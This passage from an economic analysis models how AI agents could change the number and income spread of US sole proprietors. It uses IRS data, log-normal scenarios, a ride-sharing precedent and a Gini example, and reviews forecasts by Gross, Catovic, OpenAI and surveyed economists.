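where Φ⁻¹(F) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share F below it. Here that gives 1.21 − (−0.52), or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for three industries and turns each spread into a top share and a Gini coefficient with the formulas used earlier for Catovic's model.

| Spread, s | Where it applies | Top 1%'s share | Gini coefficient |
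|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Illustration: people in one trade who work similar hours | 6% | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | Construction | 11% | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | Transport and warehousing, including Uber drivers | 18% | 0.68 |
| 1.7 | All sole proprietors | 27% | 0.77 |
| 1.9 | Professional, scientific and technical services | 34% | 0.82 |
| 2.85 | App Store publishers, by downloads | 70% | 0.96 |

Incomes from capacity-limited services have a wider spread in the tax records than the 0.8 in the illustration, probably because people work very different hours. The records include both people who drive every day and people who drive only on an occasional Saturday.

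The true spreads are probably even wider. The tax tables sort owners by receipts, so the top group includes some owners with large receipts and almost no profit. A log-normal distribution also cannot include losses, which are common. The 88% of retail proprietors with receipts of $100,000 or less together lost nearly $1 billion in 2022.

For scalable products, the best sign that the spread is changing is the ratio of top-decile to median revenue on Stripe Atlas, which rose from 34 to 61. The earlier estimates of the spread depend on what "top decile" means, which Carey doesn't specify. The higher estimate, a rise from 2.75 to 3.21, takes it as the 90th percentile:

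$$s = \frac{\ln(\text{ratio})}{1.282}$$

The lower estimate, a rise from about 1.8 to 2.0, takes it as the average of the top tenth and comes from solving

$$\text{ratio} = 10\,e^{s^2/2}\,\Phi(s-1.282)$$

RevenueCat's data are useful for choosing between these readings because the cutoffs are clear. The median new subscription app makes $72 a month and the top tenth starts at $2,574, which gives a spread of 2.8. This favours the higher reading and is close to the 2.85 that fits the App Store.

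### Three scenarios

Suppose the 31 million owners fall into three groups. Desk services are what the tax authority calls "professional, scientific and technical services", with about 4 million owners and $100 billion. Agents can do much of this work. Hands-on services and shops account for nearly all the other owners.

| | Owners | Total take-home income | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
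| Hands-on services and shops | 26 million | $300 billion | $11,500 | 1.7 |
| Desk services | 4 million | $100 billion | $25,000 | 1.9 |
| Scalable products | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 | 2.85 |

Nobody counts the owners of scalable products, so the last row is a guess. Its average is a little above the $8,300 that sole proprietors make in arts, entertainment and recreation. But there is good reason to keep the group small. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that most Americans who use ChatGPT for a business run things like consulting practices, online stores, beauty practices and restaurants, and that few are launching technology companies.

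Here, a living wage means $45,300 a year, or $21.77 an hour for full-time work. The hourly rate is the 2026 estimate from MIT's *Living Wage Calculator* of what a single adult in Texas needs to earn to cover basic needs, as reported by the Star-Telegram. Self-employed people need somewhat more because they also pay the employer's share of payroll tax.

In a group with average income m, the share of owners who take home more than T is

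$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/T) - s^2/2}{s}\right)$$

and the share of the group's income that goes to those owners is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/T) + s^2/2}{s}\right)$$

For desk services, with m at $25,000 and T at $45,300, the first formula gives 10.3%, or about 413,000 owners. Raising T until only 1% of all owners are above it, then adding up those owners' income with the second formula, gives the top 1%'s share across all three groups. For 2022, that T is about $167,000.

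Suppose that agents raise the number of desk-service owners by half and triple the number who sell scalable products, while hands-on services stay as they are. The total rises by 4 million, to 35 million. This increase is plausible, since nonemployer businesses have grown by 2.7% a year since 2012, according to U.S. Census Bureau data, and at that rate it would take between four and five years to add as many. The three scenarios differ in what happens to income.

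- **Fixed demand:** customers spend no more than before, so 6 million desk owners share $100 billion and 3 million product owners share $10 billion.
- **Growing demand:** income grows as fast as the number of owners, to $150 billion and $30 billion.
- **Scalable services:** demand grows in the same way, but agents let the best consultants and designers serve any number of clients, so the spread in desk services rises from 1.9 to 2.85.

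| | 2022 | Fixed demand | Growing demand | Scalable services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 31 million | 35 million | 35 million | 35 million |
| Total take-home income | $410 billion | $410 billion | $480 billion | $480 billion |
| Owners earning a living wage | 1.71 million | 1.72 million | 1.97 million | 1.66 million |
| Product owners among them | 25,000 | 29,000 | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Median take-home income | $2,700 | $2,300 | $2,600 | $1,900 |
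| Top 1%'s share | 31% | 30% | 33% | 44% |

The 2022 figure of 1.71 million may be too low, because about 3.5 million proprietors had receipts above $100,000 and their profits averaged $82,000. The calculation also compares 2022 incomes with a 2026 living wage. Both problems affect every column, so the differences between columns are more reliable than the figures themselves.

If demand stays fixed, four million more people go into business, but the number who earn a living hardly changes. The median product owner's income falls from about $170 a year to less than $60. If demand grows with entry, about 260,000 more people earn a living, and most of them sell desk services because there are so few product owners to begin with.

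If services become scalable, fewer owners earn a living than in 2022, even though customers pay them $70 billion more. The number of desk owners earning a living falls from 413,000 to 307,000. Only a large change would cause such a drop. If demand grows, the number earning a living stays above its 2022 level until the spread in desk services passes about 2.65.

Widening the product spread by 15%, as on Stripe Atlas, would reduce the number of product owners earning a living from 76,000 to about 54,000. It would raise the overall top share by only about one percentage point, because products make up so little of solo income. The forecast depends much more on the spread for hands-on services. If that spread were 0.8, the top 1% of hands-on owners would take 6% of the group's income instead of 27%, but only about 450,000 owners would earn a living wage instead of 1.3 million. The group's average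 income is $11,500, so a more equal distribution would leave nearly everyone below the living wage of $45,300.

### Which scenario fits the evidence?

Ride-sharing is a useful precedent because apps let almost anyone with a car become a driver. In Dungan and Snyder's figures, the number of sole proprietors driving taxis, limousines and ride-share cars rose from 230,000 in 2013 to 1.12 million in 2021, while their combined profit rose from $2.4 billion to $4.3 billion. Average profit per driver therefore fell from $10,300 to $3,800. The figures for 2019, before the pandemic, are similar. Part of the fall is due to newcomers who drove only a few hours a week, and reported profits may be too low if tax deductions for car use exceed what drivers spend.

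In ride-sharing, each 1% rise in the number of drivers brings roughly 0.4% more total income, which is between what we would expect under fixed and growing demand. The ratio was almost the same in professional services between 2021 and 2022, when the number of proprietors rose 6.4% and their total profit rose 2.5%. But prices rose about 7% that year, so profit fell in real terms. Books are closer to fixed demand, since tripling the number of releases raised readers' total benefit by only about 10%.

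If we apply the ride-sharing ratio to the scenarios, desk income would be about $117 billion and product income $15 billion. About 1.8 million owners, 5% more than in 2022, would earn a living wage, and the top 1% would still get 31% of income. This seems the most likely outcome over the next four or five years if services stay limited by working hours.

AI agents will probably spread income at first. On Upwork, freelancers with strong profiles have been losing their lead in work exposed to AI, whereas their lead would have grown if services had become scalable. But Upwork sells work by the project, so a consultant who left to sell a product that does the consulting would no longer appear in its data.

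The number of new owners is also uncertain. If lack of money is the main thing that stops people from starting a business, cheap agents should bring in many new owners. The tax study that NBER summarises found little sign that lack of money held people back between 2000 and 2015. Rising house prices, which give homeowners more to borrow against, didn't lead more people into self-employment. Lack of skills could still have kept people out, and agents help more with that than with lack of money.

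### Inequality in the whole population

Sole proprietors' profits were about 1.6% of the US economy in 2022. Even in the scalable services scenario, the top 1% of owners receive only $85 billion more than before, or a third of 1% of the economy. National inequality therefore depends less on how evenly profits are divided among owners than on what they would have earned without the business.

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, ten have no income, thirty earn $30,000, forty earn $60,000, fifteen earn $100,000 and five earn $250,000. The average is about $60,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.39. Ten of the adults then start solo businesses. One business makes $200,000 and the other nine make $5,000 each.

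| What the ten did before | Gini coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|
| They had no work | 0.38 |
| They had $60,000 jobs and kept them, with the business on the side | 0.40 |
| They had $60,000 jobs and left them, and nobody replaced them | 0.46 |
| For comparison: they lost $60,000 jobs and started nothing | 0.47 |

The businesses are identical in the first three rows, but inequality falls slightly in one and rises sharply in another. If the ten left their jobs and ten people without work filled them, inequality would be 0.38, the same as in the first row. So it matters a great deal whether the old jobs still exist.

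The last two rows show the case that worries people about AI. If AI eliminates ten average jobs, inequality rises from 0.39 to 0.47, and it falls only to 0.46 when the ten people start businesses. Someone who compared the population before and after would see more solo businesses and more inequality, and might blame the businesses for inequality that the job losses caused.

Most current owners look more like the second row. The median owner's $2,700 a year can only be a sideline or a hobby, and owners also earned a wage in more than half of the ownership jobs that Goetz and colleagues traced. In the example, side income widens the gap a little because it goes to people with average jobs and none goes to people without work. It would narrow the gap if low-paid workers had the sidelines instead.

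Evidence that AI has destroyed jobs is mostly limited to young workers. Emerging Europe reports on research by Erik Brynjolfsson in which employment of young people in software engineering and customer support fell by about a fifth. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it does not find that AI has displaced workers generally.

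People that young are badly placed to make up the loss by starting a business, because they rarely have customers, savings or years of experience in a trade. OpenAI warns that the entry-level work where people gain expertise may disappear before anything replaces it.

### What others forecast

Bill Gross, founder of the startup incubator Idealab, makes the most optimistic forecast. In *U.S. labor force may resemble China's army of one-man companies* (Pringle, 2026), he says the United States could have 30 million one-person companies, the number investors told him China has, and that this would "do a lot for income equality". He hopes the companies will be "very small but all very profitable".

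The United States already has the 30 million solo owners in Gross's forecast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025) reports 30.4 million nonemployer businesses for 2023, and Fortune cites estimates that there are now more than 41 million solo owners. The forecast therefore depends on how much profit they make. For 30 million owners to take home $45,300 each, they would need about $1.36 trillion a year, more than three times what all sole proprietors made in 2022. Gross doesn't explain where customers would get that money.

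Idealab gives away 1.2 million AI-generated business ideas, and Gross welcomes several people taking the same one because he expects them to adapt it to different markets. This works for repair services in Egypt and Venezuela, but two apps based on the same idea would compete in the same app store.

Catovic predicts the opposite, that limited attention will leave only a few companies viable. He or she treats falling revenue per builder as a proven result of the model, but describes the claims about market structure as "structured conjectures". The typical owner's income also falls in the scenarios above, but more owners still earn a living than Catovic suggests.

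OpenAI forecasts wide participation if people can turn access to AI into income, and it calls differences in their ability to do so a "conversion gap". Its own data show such a gap opening among companies. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth for AI use generated 8.3 times as much output per active user from OpenAI's models as the median firm did, up from 2.6 times in January. If solo owners differ as much in how they use agents, their incomes should become more unequal. But a firm can generate a lot of text to little purpose, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean good results.

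Economists have made few forecasts about solo businesses, but some about AI and inequality. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 69 economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that case, the median forecast is that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. They hold about 71.2% now, according to Morningstar.

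The economists also expect that, with rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of the fall. They are very uncertain, with an 80% range for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%. Most of the change they forecast is in jobs and wealth, where the example of 100 adults suggests it would matter most.

The 14% looks low now because the economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4% to 41%. An AI that runs a business as well as a good chief executive would remove the advantage that strong owners had in Kenya, and the profits would go to whoever had the customers or owned the brand or the AI.

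Much of that ownership is already concentrated. Pringle cites Federal Reserve data showing that the top 1% of US households own more than half of the shares that households hold. Bank of America Institute economists, cited in Fortune's article on the economist Joseph Stiglitz, find that recent productivity gains are going to corporate profits while labour income falls as a share of the economy. Stiglitz argues that the country lacks the institutions to correct this. Part of any such fall could be statistical, because a consultant who leaves a payroll to work alone earns business income instead of wages. But the profits of one-person businesses are too small for this to explain much so far.

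### What to measure

We can use the same tax tables to tell the scenarios apart. In 2022, proprietors in professional services made an average of $25,900. If the number of owners grew by 50%, that average would fall to around $17,000 before inflation under fixed demand and stay the same under growing demand.

A fall in small owners' share of profit would be a sign that services are becoming scalable. In 2022, proprietors in professional services with receipts of $100,000 or less earned 22.1% of that industry's profit. If the spread rose to 2.85 and they still made up 87% of owners, their share would fall to about 4%. Even a fall to 15% would be a clear warning.

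The IRS published its figures for 2022 in the spring of 2025, so figures for 2026, the first full year of capable agents, may not appear until 2029. Stripe could provide an answer much sooner if it published the share of solo founders' revenue that goes to the top 1% each year and defined "top decile". It would also need to count founders who never made a sale separately, since they pull down the median.

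The most useful figure for measuring inequality in the whole population would be each new owner's previous wage. If Goetz and colleagues repeated their work with linked tax records for people who started businesses in 2025 and 2026, the results would show how many kept their jobs, how many left them and how many had none. Linking the records to former employers would also show whether those firms replaced the people who left.
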